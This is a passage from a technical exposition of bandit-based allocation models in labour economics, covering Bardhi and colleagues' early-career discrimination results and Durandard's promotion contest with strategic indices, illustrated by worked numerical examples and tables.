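When a task's payoff is multiplied by the outputs of the other tasks, the optimal rule needs a different index. A task is "augmenting" if some amount of attention would raise its idle output by enough to outweigh the delay, and augmenting tasks always come first. Among them, those with high direct payoffs come later, after improvements to other tasks have multiplied those payoffs. This order reverses among the remaining tasks, where those with high direct payoffs come first. Glazebrook and Greatrix showed that a transformation of Nash's index avoids this reversal, since it is always positive and the task with the highest value is always the best choice.

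The order of training can change as a result. Suppose two workers each need two periods of training, succeed with probability 1/4 before completing it, and always succeed afterwards. The first worker's probability rises to 0.4 after one period, while the second's does not rise until training ends. If successes add up, the manager should train the first worker first. If a project needs both workers to succeed, the early improvement of 0.15 adds little while the other worker succeeds only a quarter of the time. Training the second worker first delays this improvement by two periods, but the second worker then always succeeds. This order is better if β² > 1/4, or β > 1/2.

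## How much of the budget each agent receives

An index rule gives the principal the highest payoff she can get, but an agent who earns a fixed wage whenever he works has no stake in that payoff. He cares about how much of the budget he receives and how soon. With the wage set at 1, agent i's normalised payoff is

U_i = E ∫₀^∞ r e^(−rt) k_i(t) dt,

his expected discounted share of the budget.

Bardhi and colleagues calculate these payoffs for two workers who know no more about their own quality than the employer does. They mainly study workers who are almost equally promising, with p_b just below p_a, and ask how much this small lead is worth over a career. In the surgical referrals that motivate their model, the economist Heather Sarsons found that female surgeons were on average only slightly less able than male surgeons.

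### Breakdown arms

On breakdown arms, worker a has the job for ever if he is good. If he is bad, he has it for an expected discounted time of r/(λ + r). His payoff is therefore

U_a = p_a + (1 − p_a) r/(λ + r),

exactly what he would get if b did not exist. Worker b has to wait for a to fail, and the expected discount factor at that moment is (1 − p_a)λ/(λ + r). From then on b is in the position that a had at the start, so

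U_b = (1 − p_a) λ/(λ + r) × [p_b + (1 − p_b) r/(λ + r)].

In the running example, a gets 0.667 and b gets 1/3 × 5/9 = 0.185. The remaining 0.148 is the discounted time after both have failed, when the employer gains nothing from either and would take any outside option, however small.

As p_b approaches p_a, the bracket approaches U_a, so the ratio of b's payoff to a's tends to

(1 − p_a) λ/(λ + r).

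If both priors are close to 1/2, the ratio of what b receives to what a receives is 1/3, with a getting 0.667 and b 0.222. The ratio does not approach 1 as a's lead shrinks, because b's wait does not shrink with it. Bardhi and colleagues call this outcome spiraling.

Faster learning shortens b's wait but does not remove the gap between the two workers. As λ goes to infinity, the employer detects a bad worker at once, and the ratio tends to 1 − p_a. With both priors at 1/2, a then gets 1/2 and b gets 1/4. Worker b has a lasting job only if he is good and a is bad. If both are good, a works forever and the employer never learns that b is good.

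Which agent the employer starts with barely affects her own payoff but greatly affects the agents' payoffs. Suppose p_a is 0.50 and p_b is 0.49. She earns 0.663 if she starts with a and 0.660 if she starts with b. Starting with b instead of a raises b's payoff from 0.22 to 0.66 and lowers a's from 0.67 to 0.23.

Onuchic (2022), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, calls the unequal outcome "constrained efficient" because a planner who had to learn in the same way could do no better than the employer. She contrasts it with learning traps, some of which are inefficient as well as discriminatory. Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, study such a trap. The firms in their model ignore the future value of information and seldom hire minority workers, so they never learn that they underestimate these workers. A temporary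 subsidy, or the Rooney Rule, which requires firms to interview minority candidates, can correct this. The employer in Bardhi and colleagues' model already takes the value of information into account, so there is no such mistake to correct.

### Breakthrough arms

On breakthrough arms, b gets nothing if a succeeds during his grace period. Otherwise the two are on equal terms afterwards, and without an outside option each can expect half of the remaining discounted time. The probability that a has no success during the grace period is (1 − p_a)/(1 − p_b), and the discount factor at its end is (o_b/o_a)^(r/λ), where o_a and o_b are the starting odds. It follows that

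U_b = (1/2) × (1 − p_a)/(1 − p_b) × (o_b/o_a)^(r/λ),

and a gets the rest. In the example, b's payoff is 1/2 × 3/4 × 0.707 = 0.265 and a's is 0.735.

As p_b approaches p_a, both fractions tend to 1 and both payoffs to 1/2. Bardhi and colleagues call this self-correction. With p_b at 0.49 and p_a at 0.50, the grace period lasts only 0.02 units of time, and the payoffs are 0.52 and 0.48.

The contrast between the two kinds of arm applies to workers who start out nearly equal. In the running example, where the priors are 1/2 and 1/3, the gap between the workers is almost the same, at 0.48 with breakdowns and 0.47 with breakthroughs. The gap can even be larger with breakthroughs. In a 2023 version of their paper, Bardhi and colleagues give a case with priors of 2/3 and 1/3 and a signal rate of 5, where the gap is 0.621 with breakthroughs and 0.598 with breakdowns.

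An employer who could choose how to monitor might not choose the more equal method. With both priors at 1/2 and a signal rate of 2 in either case, she earns 0.667 from breakdown arms and 0.625 from breakthrough arms.

### Jobs with both successes and failures

Bardhi and colleagues consider jobs in which good workers produce successes at rate λ_h and bad workers produce failures at rate λ_ℓ. They call such a job breakthrough-salient if λ_h is larger and breakdown-salient if λ_ℓ is larger.

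In a breakdown-salient job, agent a stays until he fails, whether or not he has a success first, so the limiting ratio is the one above with λ_ℓ in place of λ. The same is true when the two rates are equal, because the belief about a then stays above p_b until a signal arrives. In a breakthrough-salient job, agent a again has a grace period, which shrinks to zero as the difference between the priors approaches zero. Bardhi and colleagues prove that the payoffs converge in every breakthrough-salient job but in no breakdown-salient job.

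The table shows the gap U_a − U_b when p_a is 1/2 and the two rates add up to 2, again without an outside option.

| Rate of successes | Rate of failures | Gap if p_b = 1/3 | Gap if p_b = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.04 |

When the workers are almost equal, the gap drops sharply once successes are slightly more frequent than failures. Bardhi and colleagues prove that the gap changes smoothly with the success and failure rates for any fixed pair of priors, so it jumps only in the limit as the priors become equal.

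They also prove that the gap grows as failures become rarer, throughout the breakdown-salient range and for some distance beyond it. A bad worker a then lasts longer, which helps him and delays b. Further into the breakthrough-salient range, a shorter grace period works against a, and the gap usually declines, as in the table. They have no proof of this decline and rely on extensive numerical computation. If the priors are far enough apart, the gap may not decline.

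### Many workers and few tasks

Bardhi and colleagues extend the model to a large market. It has a unit mass of employers with one task each, a mass α > 1 of a-workers and a mass β of b-workers. Everyone sees every signal, and wages are fixed at first.

On breakthrough arms, all the a-workers take turns, and each starts with a share 1/α of a task. Those who succeed get a full task forever. Once the belief about the others falls to p_b, the b-workers join the rotation. This happens almost immediately if the priors are close, so the two groups' payoffs still converge.

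On breakdown arms, each employer keeps an a-worker until he fails and then replaces him with an a-worker whom nobody has tried. The first b-worker gets a task only when there are no untried a-workers left, at time

T_b = (1/(λp_a)) ln[(1 − p_a)/(1 − αp_a)].

If αp_a is 1 or more, there are enough good a-workers to fill every task, and no b-worker ever gets one.

Suppose both priors are close to 1/2, with r = 1, λ = 2 and β = 1. If α is 1.25, the b-workers wait 0.29 units of time and their average payoff is 29 per cent of the a-workers'. If α is 1.5, they wait 0.69 units and their average payoff falls to 14 per cent of the a-workers'. Bardhi and colleagues prove that the limiting inequality grows with both α and β. Additional a-workers delay every b-worker, and additional b-workers compete only with other b-workers for what the a-workers leave. A recession that removes tasks therefore hurts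 both groups, but b-workers lose proportionally more.

### Why flexible wages do not close the gap

One might expect b-workers to get round the delay by offering to work for less. To examine this, Bardhi and colleagues let wages adjust and look for a matching from which no employer or worker wants to deviate, even briefly. In this matching, the workers with the highest beliefs have the tasks, and a worker with belief p earns

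(p − p_M)v,

where p_M is the belief about the least promising worker whom employers are willing to hire. Workers without a task earn nothing, and all employers make the same profit.

At the start, there are more a-workers than tasks, so p_M equals p_a and neither group earns anything, not even the a-workers with tasks. But an a-worker who does not fail gains a better reputation and a higher wage, while one who fails loses only a job that paid little. Flow earnings, max{0, (p − p_M)v}, are convex in the belief, so a worker benefits on average from the chance to prove himself. The b-workers get this chance only at time T_b, as they do with fixed wages.

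In the paper's example, α = 1.25, β = 1 and both priors are close to 1/2. At first 80 per cent of a-workers have a task and no b-workers do. In the long run only good workers keep their tasks, which leaves half of the a-workers and 37.5 per cent of the b-workers employed. The average wages of employed workers in the two groups eventually converge, because employers become almost certain that all of them are good. But the gap in average earnings across all workers, counting those without tasks, tends to about 0.06 per unit of time when v = 1. The gap is permanent only if there are more good workers than tasks. If there are fewer, every b-worker eventually gets a chance, and only the effects of the delay remain.

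Could b-workers pay to be tried? Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici (2024), in *Online Appendix of “Early-Career Discrimination”*, allow negative wages down to a fixed limit. The a-workers are just as willing to pay, so the order of hiring stays the same and the payments go to the employers. The proof covers payments of up to

λp_b(1 − p_b)v/(λp_b + r)

per unit of time when the priors are nearly equal and there are more good workers than tasks, though not more good a-workers than tasks. With priors of 1/2 and the running values of λ, r and v, the limit is 0.25. For larger payments, they only conjecture that b-workers would compete away everything they could gain from a job.

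The large market fills tasks with the most promising workers, but it is not fully efficient. Information about workers is public, so an employer who tries a worker pays the whole cost of learning but shares the benefit with competitors. Employers therefore give up on uncertain workers too early and take their outside options.

### Inconclusive signals and mistaken beliefs

Self-correction also occurs when signals are inconclusive. If bad workers succeed occasionally, but less often than good ones, worker a still has limited time to produce his first success, and that time goes to zero as the priors become equal. Bardhi and colleagues prove that the payoffs converge for any success rates with λ_h > λ_ℓ.

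The result for inconclusive breakdowns is weaker. Let good workers fail at rate λ_h and bad ones at a higher rate λ_ℓ. The employer may now return to a worker who has failed before, which makes payoffs hard to compute. Bardhi and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming the worst for a after his first failure, namely that b has the job for ever. Worker a is still ahead if his expected discounted time before the first failure exceeds 1/2, which requires

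p_a λ_h/(λ_h + r) + (1 − p_a) λ_ℓ/(λ_ℓ + r) < 1/2.

With a prior of 1/2 and r = 1, failure rates of 0.5 and 1 meet this condition, because the left-hand side is 0.42. Rates of 1 and 2 give 0.58, so the proof does not settle whether the gap survives. In simulations that follow agent a up to his second or third failure, spiraling occurs for a wider range of rates. This suggests that the condition is stricter than necessary, but does not show that spiraling always occurs.

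A mistaken belief on the employer's part can also cause spiraling. If both workers are good with probability 1/2 but she believes that b's probability is 0.49, she starts with a. On breakdown arms, the payoffs are then 0.667 for a and 0.222 for b. On breakthrough arms, the same mistake reduces b's payoff very little, because her belief about a soon falls to 0.49 if he has no success.

### Possible remedies

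If the employer cannot see which group a worker belongs to, she has to choose the first worker at random. With breakdown arms and priors of 0.50 and 0.49, this lowers her payoff by less than 0.002, and the workers' payoffs become 0.45 and 0.44. Her loss rises with the difference between the workers and is 0.028 with priors of 1/2 and 1/3.

Bardhi and colleagues cite evidence that blind orchestra auditions substantially increased women's chances of reaching the final round. Blind hiring may also change who applies, which their model leaves out. *Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply* (Boring, Coffman and colleagues, 2026) reports a large online experiment in which candidates could apply for a technical coding task with a résumé that either showed or hid their gender and age. Candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the task applied more often when the résumé hid them.

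Giving both workers a pass-fail test before hiring may help worker b less than one would expect. Since a wins every tie, b starts first only if he passes and a fails. When the priors are nearly equal and the test is nearly perfect, this happens with probability p_a(1 − p_a), which is at most 1/4. With priors of 1/2 and breakdown arms, such a test raises b's payoff from 0.22 to 0.31, but a still gets 0.58. A finer test, such as a continuous score, almost never produces a tie. Even a slightly higher score can then outweigh a's lead, and b's chance of starting first can approach 1/2 as the priors converge.

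A rule could also require the employer to start with b until the beliefs are equal. Bardhi and colleagues expect such a rule to have lasting effects on breakdown arms but only temporary ones on breakthrough arms. They also warn that it can cause reverse discrimination if it lasts too long. In the two-worker model with priors of 0.50 and 0.49, b catches up after 0.02 units of work without a failure. If the rule continues even slightly longer, b is ahead and keeps the job until he fails.

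Equal access to training need not help either. Suppose that a bad worker can pay a private cost before entering the market to become good with probability π. On breakdown arms, this is worth πλ/(λ + r) to the worker whom the employer will try first. To the other it is worth only

π[λ/(λ + r)]²(1 − q),

where q is the probability that the first worker is good after the training stage. If π is 1/2, costs are uniform between 0 and 1, and both priors are close to 1/2, the two values are 0.33 and 0.09. The favoured worker invests more, which justifies the employer's choice, and the payoff ratio falls from 0.33 to at most 0.28. Worker b may be the favoured one, because expectations about who will invest can reverse a small initial lead. There is also an equilibrium in which both become equally good, but the employer then has to randomise in b's favour by exactly the right amount.

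### Star jobs, guardian jobs and the evidence

Applying these results to an occupation requires knowing whether successes or failures reveal more about its workers, and Bardhi and colleagues suggest judging this from the distribution of performance. In a star job, most people perform at a similar level and a few do far better, as studies have found in entertainment, sport and academic research. In a guardian job, most people have clean records and a few do much worse, a pattern similar to that in the usual measures of surgical outcomes.

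Another proposed index for each occupation is the rate of major visible failures divided by the combined rate of major visible failures and successes. This index depends on the mix of workers as well as on the signal rates. If 30 per cent of workers are good, good workers succeed at rate 1.2 and bad ones fail at rate 0.8, then failures make up 61 per cent of all signals, even though the job is breakthrough-salient and would be self-correcting. An empirical test would have to separate the effect of the worker mix from that of the signal rates.

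The existing evidence is consistent with the model but does not test it directly. Bardhi and colleagues point to a referral gap for female surgeons, an unexplained pay gap among newly trained physicians, and racial wage gaps that widen with experience, but other causes could produce the same patterns. They also suggest the model could explain why racial gaps in wages and employment are large in low-skill occupations but absent in high-skill ones. That explanation works only if low-skill jobs mostly reveal failures and high-skill jobs mostly reveal successes, yet surgeons and airline pilots, two of their examples of guardian jobs, are highly skilled. A more direct test would compare medical specialties. Researchers already have data on pay by gender, race and ethnicity in those specialties, but they would still need to measure how visible successes and failures are.

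## Motivating agents with a promotion: the strategic index

In Bardhi and colleagues' model, a worker earns a wage whenever he has the task, so he always wants it. In Durandard's promotion contest, the task requires effort from the worker and the organisation cannot pay him for it, so he will do it only for the chance of a promotion.

The principal allocates this demanding task among N workers. She earns a flow payoff π(x) only while the worker assigned to it exerts effort, which costs him c per unit of time. The payoff depends on his type x, which can be the belief that he is good, as in the earlier sections, or a skill that grows with practice.

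The principal ends the contest by promoting one worker or by hiring someone from outside. A promoted worker gets a one-time benefit worth g. From then on the organisation compensates him for his effort, so he works willingly and the principal gives him the task permanently.

A promotion does not make a worker more productive, so the principal gains nothing directly from awarding it. It also prevents her from switching to someone else. If the workers needed no motivation, she would follow the ordinary Gittins rule and never promote anyone. But workers will not make an effort if they know they will never be promoted, so she would get nothing by following that rule.

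Durandard shows that the principal can get the workers to carry out a plan exactly when each worker's expected future gain is never negative. If τ is the time at which the contest ends, worker i's condition at any earlier time t is

E_t [ e^(−r(τ−t)) g × 1{i promoted} − ∫ₜ^τ e^(−r(s−t)) c dT_i(s) ] ≥ 0,

where E_t is the expectation given everything observed by time t. Past effort does not appear in this condition, because a worker can stop at any moment and save all his future costs.

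### The highest target a worker will accept

Suppose first that there is only one worker. The principal wants to postpone the promotion because she learns more about him in the meantime and his output is the same. She therefore sets the highest target that he will accept. Suppose his type is at its lowest level so far, m, and he will get the promotion if his type reaches x̄ before it falls below m, and nothing otherwise. His promotion threshold P(m) is the highest x̄ for which he is willing to work on these terms.

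Under these terms, the agent gets nothing after a new low because the principal will then offer him a new target, again the highest he will accept. That offer is worth zero to him if she can set the target high enough to use up his whole expected gain.

For the running example, let effort cost 1 per unit of time and let a promotion be worth 2 to either agent. Suppose a and b are breakdown arms. A target belief then amounts to a trial of some length T without a breakdown, and agent a is just willing to start if

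g e^(−rT) [p + (1 − p)e^(−λT)] = c [ p(1 − e^(−rT))/r + (1 − p)(1 − e^(−(r+λ)T))/(r + λ) ].

The left-hand side is the discounted value of the promotion times the probability of getting through the trial. The right-hand side is the expected cost of effort. With an initial belief of 1/2, the solution is T = 0.93, by which time the belief has risen to 0.86. Agent b starts with a belief of 1/3 and will accept a trial of length 0.84, which raises his belief to 0.73.

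Agent a's prospects improve as he works without a breakdown. After 0.5 units of time, his expected future gain is 0.79, so he would continue even if the principal raised the target. But he would have refused to start if he had expected her to raise it. The principal therefore keeps the target unchanged while his type is above its lowest level so far. When his type reaches a new low, the old target is no longer worth the effort, and she must lower it or he will quit.

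Durandard adapts this logic from McClellan's *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (2022), which studies a regulator who decides whether to approve a drug while the company pays for the clinical trials and can abandon them at any time. If the regulator ran the trials herself, she would approve the drug at one fixed level of evidence and reject it at another. Fixed levels would still be optimal if the company could refuse to take part only at the outset. But when the company can quit partway through, the regulator does better by lowering the approval standard when poor results are about to make the company quit. The standard falls only when the evidence reaches a new low, and it never rises again. If the evidence falls far enough, she lets the company quit.

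As a result, drugs approved after longer trials are more likely to be ineffective. McClellan compares the pattern to Milton Harris and Bengt Holmström's model of wages, in which a worker's wage stays constant until competition from other employers forces it up. Wages are rigid in that model because workers dislike risk, but risk aversion plays no part here.

In McClellan's model, the standard stays constant at first even if the evidence worsens, because the regulator also wants good drugs approved soon and starts with a standard that leaves the company something to gain. Durandard's principal has no reason of her own to promote anyone, so she sets the highest acceptable target from the start.

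Breakthrough arms need separate treatment, because their type reaches a new low at every moment of silence. During a short interval dt, the worker pays c dt and has a chance λp dt of a success that earns him the promotion. He is willing to work for that chance alone as long as

p ≥ c/(λg),

which is 1/4 in the example. Above this belief, motivating him costs the principal nothing, since she can promote him at his first success, when there is nothing left to learn. Below it, even a certain promotion after a success is too little. Durandard's solution then adds a random chance of promotion without a success, just large enough to keep him working. At a belief of 0.2, successes arrive at an expected rate of 0.4 and he needs promotions at a rate of 0.5, so random promotions have to make up the other 0.1.

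### From the threshold to an index

The principal cannot withdraw a promotion, so she cannot use anything she learns about the worker afterwards. Durandard accounts for this by modifying the worker's reward stream. Before the promotion, the stream is his ordinary expected output, π(x). From the promotion on, it is constant and equals the normalised payoff she expects from using him for ever, given his type when she promotes him. For an agent promoted at a belief of 0.86, this constant is 0.86v, and later breakdowns do not change it.

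The strategic index is the Gittins index of this modified stream, that is, the highest ratio of expected discounted reward to expected discounted time, with the stream as the reward.

For a breakdown arm at the start of a trial of length T, the best plan is to stop at a breakdown during the trial and otherwise to continue for ever. A good agent then works for ever. The normalised time that the principal can expect to spend on a bad agent is

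B = [r + λe^(−(r+λ)T)] / (r + λ),

and the index is pv/[p + (1 − p)B]. If T is infinite, B is r/(r + λ) and this is the ordinary Gittins index. If T is zero, B is 1 and the index is the expected payoff pv. The strategic index lies between the two because the principal can drop a bad agent only if he fails during his trial. In the example it is 0.73 for a and 0.56 for b, compared with Gittins indices of 0.75 and 0.60.

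The index contest combines the index with the promotion threshold:

- The principal gives the task to workers according to an index delegation rule that uses their strategic indices.
- She promotes the first worker whose type reaches his threshold P(m), where m is the lowest type he has had so far.
- She takes the outside option if the running minimum of every worker's index falls to its value before she has promoted anyone.

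Durandard proves that no promotion scheme the agents are willing to carry out gives the principal a higher payoff. In the example, agent a goes first and wins the promotion with probability 0.58. If a fails, b gets a trial, and b's overall chance of promotion is 0.19. Both fail with probability 0.23.

The principal's payoff is 0.604. She would earn 0.500 by promoting a at once, and 0.611 if the agents needed no motivation. The loss of 0.007 relative to this last case arises when a is bad but passes his trial, and she never tries b. She promotes a bad agent a with probability 0.08, but by then discounting has reduced what b could have added.

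An agent's strategic index depends on his ability, his costs and how much he values the promotion. If agent a valued the promotion at only 1, his index would be 0.69, lower than the 0.71 of an agent with a belief of 0.48 who values it at 2. The principal would try the second agent first because he would accept a longer trial, even though he is less likely to be good.

### A job with dead ends

Durandard's example has two identical workers whose type is their current productivity. While a worker has the task and makes an effort, his productivity rises at a constant speed μ. Dead ends arrive at rate λ, and each one drops his productivity to zero, so he has to start again with a new approach. The principal never takes the outside option because its value is too low.

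A worker who starts from his lowest type so far has to work for a time t̄ without a dead end to win the promotion. The probability of this is e^(−λt̄). A dead end brings him to zero, where his next trial is again worth nothing to him on balance. The highest acceptable target therefore satisfies

g e^(−(r+λ)t̄) = c ∫₀^t̄ e^(−(r+λ)s) ds = c [1 − e^(−(r+λ)t̄)] / (r + λ),

and solving for t̄ gives

t̄ = ln(1 + g(r + λ)/c) / (r + λ).

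The 2023 draft has a different equation, λc ∫₀^t̄ e^(−(r+λ)s) ds = g, which appears to be a slip. It leaves out the discounting of the prize and the risk of not getting it, and its left-hand side can never exceed λc/(r + λ). With r = 0.1, λ = 0.5, c = 1 and g = 2, used here instead of the usual values, that limit is about 0.83, so the draft's equation has no solution. The corrected formula gives a trial of 1.31 units of time.

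The probability that worker 1 wins the promotion before worker 2 has had a chance is e^(−λt̄), or 0.52. The draft instead gives 1 − e^(−λt̄), which is the probability of a dead end during the trial.

Suppose both workers start at the same productivity, somewhat above zero, and the principal chooses worker 1 whenever they are level. If worker 1 reaches a dead end, he falls to zero and worker 2 gets a trial. If worker 2 also reaches a dead end, they are level again at zero, and worker 1 gets every further trial until he succeeds. Worker 2 therefore wins only if worker 1's first trial fails and his own single trial succeeds. This has probability 0.48 × 0.52, or about 0.25, which leaves 0.75 for worker 1. The workers' chances differ only because of how the principal breaks ties. If she let them take turns after the first two failures, the probabilities would be 0.67 for worker 1 and 0.33 for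 worker 2.

| Value of the promotion, g | Length of a trial | Chance that a trial succeeds | Worker 1 promoted | Worker 2 promoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 3.24 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.16 |

Worker 2's chance of promotion is q(1 − q), where q is the probability that a trial succeeds, so it never exceeds 1/4. If the prize is small, trials are short and worker 1 usually passes his first one. If the prize is large, worker 2 usually fails his only trial, and the tie-breaking rule then favours worker 1.

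The contest helps the principal here because, if one worker's productivity falls to zero, she can turn to another whose productivity is still positive. With μ = 1, a prize of 2 and both workers starting at a productivity of 1/2, her normalised payoff is 1.79. It would be 1.75 if she promoted worker 1 at once and 1.82 if the workers needed no motivation.

With more candidates, a worwho starts slightly behind can have almost no chance of promotion. Durandard calls an environment reinforcing if every worker with the highest initial index has more than some fixed chance δ of reaching his target before his type falls below its starting level. In such an environment, if K workers share the highest index, anyone who starts below them wins with a probability of at most (1 − δ)^K. With five leading workers and a success rate of 0.52 per trial, as in the dead-end example, this bound is less than 3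 per cent.

In the dead-end example, both workers expect a net gain of zero at the start, even though their chances of promotion differ, because the principal sets targets that make the expected cost of effort equal to the expected value of the prize. Worker 1 wins more often but also works more. In Bardhi and colleagues' model with fixed wages, by contrast, the worker who goes first gets a larger expected payoff. The equality in the dead-end example depends on the principal knowing each worker's costs and how much he values the promotion. If a worker's true cost is lower than she thinks, he gains from every trial, and going first is valuable again.

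### What the contest predicts about careers

An organisation could run an index contest without telling workers how they compare. Durandard describes the contest as a series of individual trial contracts, each with a target and a deadline that may depend on how the work goes. Under his contract in the running example, agent a would get the promotion after 0.93 units of time without a breakdown, whatever b's record. The principal has already compared the two agents to decide who gets the first trial.

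Durandard cites surveys in which fewer than a third of organisations used explicit rankings to appraise their staff. This fits the prediction, but formal appraisal rules may be weak evidence of how managers choose whom to promote. Durandard also notes that data on promotion guidelines are scarce.

The contest may also explain fast tracks, in which people who are promoted quickly once tend to be promoted quickly again. Thresholds never rise, so among workers with the same prospects, one who wins promotion early has a type at least as high as one who wins it late. In the dead-end example with μ = 1 and a starting productivity of 1/2, a worker who succeeds in his first trial reaches 1.81, while one who succeeds after a dead end needs only 1.31. If another contest followed at the next level, the quicker worker would start it with an advantage. Durandard's model has only one promotion, so he does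 not prove this last step.

Seniority matters for the same reason, although it is not an explicit criterion for promotion. At a given type, a worker's chance of promotion never falls with time, and the expected wait never grows. In the example, a worker who reaches 1.31 without a dead end has to keep working, but one who reaches it after a dead end gets the promotion. A poor spell on the demanding task lowers the threshold, but years of routine work would leave it unchanged, so this advantage is narrower than the one seniority usually confers.

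Raising the value of the promotion makes agents accept longer trials, so the principal learns more before she commits. In the running example with breakdown arms, this affects agent a and the principal's payoff as follows.

| Value of the promotion, g | Length of a's trial | Belief needed for promotion | Strategic index of a | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
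| 1 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.691 | 0.592 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.727 | 0.604 |
| 5 | 1.54 | 0.96 | 0.746 | 0.610 |
| No effort needed | no limit | 1 | 0.750 | 0.611 |

Durandard suggests this is one reason pay often rises more steeply towards the top of an organisation, where promoting the wrong person does the most harm. The usual explanation is that effort matters more in senior jobs. In the model, however, the principal does not pay for the prize. An organisation that did would stop raising it well before the gains ran out, because most of the benefit in the table comes from the first unit of g.

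Durandard finds that the principal should give the whole prize to one worker rather than divide it to motivate several at once, provided that effort costs are constant and a worker's expected output never falls as he works. If the principal could pay any amount, she could compensate the workers directly and follow the ordinary Gittins rule. If each worker instead receives a fixed share of his output, an index contest can remain optimal, but with different indices and thresholds. His share lowers the net cost of effort and makes the promotion more valuable to him, while the principal counts only the output she keeps.

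The contest also makes discrimination hard to detect from promotion records. A firm that always promotes the best-qualified candidate may still have given one group its trials first. Members of the other group then have less experience of demanding work and lower measured ability when the firm decides, so a comparison that controls for either would show no discrimination. An investigator would have to look at who received the early assignments.

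Sports records allow a partial check on whether such assignments matter. Nishihata (2025), in *The Value of a Chance*, studied injuries during the 1996 to 2016 seasons to Major League Baseball players who had already been All-Stars at least twice. While a star was out, teammates in the same position played substantially more. Their batting per opportunity did not clearly improve during his absence or after his return, so there was little sign that they learned by playing. But teammates who did better than expected from their earlier records were more likely to stay employed and started more games afterwards.

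This evidence supports two assumptions of the contest, that chances are scarce and that employers use what those chances reveal. It fits the version in which the type is a belief about fixed ability better than the version, used in the dead-end example, in which skill grows with practice. It does not test the thresholds, because teams can pay players for effort and because players got their chance through an injury rather than an index.

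## Why the index contest is optimal and an equilibrium

Durandard claims that the index contest is the best scheme the workers will carry out, and that the principal doesn't need to be able to commit herself, because the contest is the outcome of a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing plans at any point, given beliefs that follow Bayes' rule where it applies.

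The proof of optimality has a gap. Durandard argues that the principal cannot gain by making one worker's promotion depend on another worker's results, but an example below shows that she sometimes can. The proof supports the narrower claim that the index contest is the best scheme among those that promote each worker on his own record alone.

By the payoff identity, the principal's payoff from the contest is

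E ∫₀^∞ r e^(−rt) max_j M_j(T_j(t)) dt,

where M_j is now the running minimum of worker j's strategic index. In the running example with breakdown arms, the index is 0.727 for a and 0.564 for b. The expected discount factors at a failure during the trial, counted as zero if there is none, are 0.313 and 0.409. The payoff is therefore

0.727 × (1 − 0.313) + 0.564 × 0.313 × (1 − 0.409) = 0.604,

as before. The proof has to show that this formula is also an upper bound on what other schemes can earn.

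### A weaker condition for taking part

A worker's promised value is his expected future gain from a scheme. In the original problem, this value must never be negative, whatever has happened to the worker or his colleagues so far. Durandard first weakens this condition, so that the promised value only has to be zero or more on average, given the worker's own record, as if he could not see how his colleagues were doing.

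Suppose a's promised value is −0.1 if b has failed and 0.3 if b has not, and the two cases are equally likely. If a can see b's results, he quits in the first case, but if he can't, he expects 0.1 and carries on. So the weaker condition allows every scheme the original condition allows and some new ones, and the best payoff under it is at least as high. If the index contest reached that payoff, it would also be optimal under the original condition.

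### The best contract for one worker

Durandard adapts McClellan's method to prove that, when the principal has only one worker, her best contract is the one with the highest acceptable target. He first requires the promised value to be nonnegative only at a finite list of successively lower types, and attaches a Lagrange multiplier to each condition. Every condition binds, because if one were slack, the principal could raise the target and learn for longer. He then adds more and more types to the list until it covers the whole range.

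The rest of the proof relies on the fact that the target does not depend on the outside option. If a is a breakdown arm and the only worker, a trial of length T followed by promotion earns the principal

1/2 + W × (1/3)(1 − e^(−3T)),

where W is the outside option and the factor after it is the expected discount factor at a failure during the trial. This rises with T for every positive W, so she always prefers the longest trial that a will accept, which is 0.93.

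| Outside option W | Promote at once | Trial of 0.5 | Trial of 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.531 |
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.578 | 0.594 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.629 | 0.656 |
| 0.7 | 0.500 | 0.681 | 0.719 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.707 | 0.750 |

In the last row she does better to take the outside option immediately, but if she used a at all, she would still choose the longest trial. This is a version of Whittle's condition, under which the best way to run an arm, when it is worth running, does not depend on the outside option. The condition holds here because promoting a worker brings the principal no direct benefit. In the earlier example, the permanent contract brought her an extra 0.1 per unit of time, so the best choice depended on the outside option.

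### Promotion on a worker's own record

With several workers, the principal could base a's promotion partly on b's results. Durandard argues that she has no reason to do so. Suppose, given a's own record, she promotes him now with probability 1/2 and he gets nothing otherwise. A promotion is worth 2 to him, so his expected payoff is 1. In the cases where she would have promoted him, Durandard has her offer him a further trial worth 1 instead, so that she learns more about him.

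But this change makes a worse off. Half the time he now gets something worth 1, and otherwise he gets nothing, so he expects only 1/2. If he was barely willing to start work before, he would now refuse.

This gap can affect the result. Suppose a is unchanged, but b is good with probability 1/2, is worth only 1/2 per unit of time if good, and fails almost immediately if bad, so the principal can test b in almost no time. Since b's index is at most 1/2, under the index contest a gets his trial of 0.93 first, and b is tried only if a fails. This earns 0.5 + 0.313 × 0.25 = 0.578.

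The principal can do better by interrupting a's trial to test b once a has worked for 0.5 units of time without a breakdown.

- If b fails, she promotes a at once.
- If b passes, she extends a's trial until he has worked for 1.52 units in total, the most he will accept at that point. If a fails before then, she promotes b.

When b is bad, the principal loses nothing by promoting a early, because she has no alternative to him. At the outset a would refuse a trial of 1.52, but the chance of an early promotion makes him willing to start. The principal therefore gets a longer trial exactly when she has a good alternative to a. His promised value is 0.09 at the start and never negative afterwards, and b gives up almost nothing for a chance of promotion. The principal earns 0.582, and would earn 0.583 if nobody needed motivation.

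The principal's gain from briefly testing b during a's trial is small and depends on how quickly she can test him. In the running example, b reveals his quality no faster than a does, so she would lose at least about four times what she gained from the test.

The remaining steps apply to schemes in which each worker's promotion depends only on his own record. The principal can still use everything she knows to decide who works and when to take the outside option.

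### No leaving while a promise is outstanding

Durandard compares different contracts for the same worker by giving each one its own index. The usual calculation lets the principal leave whenever she likes, which overstates the value of some contracts.

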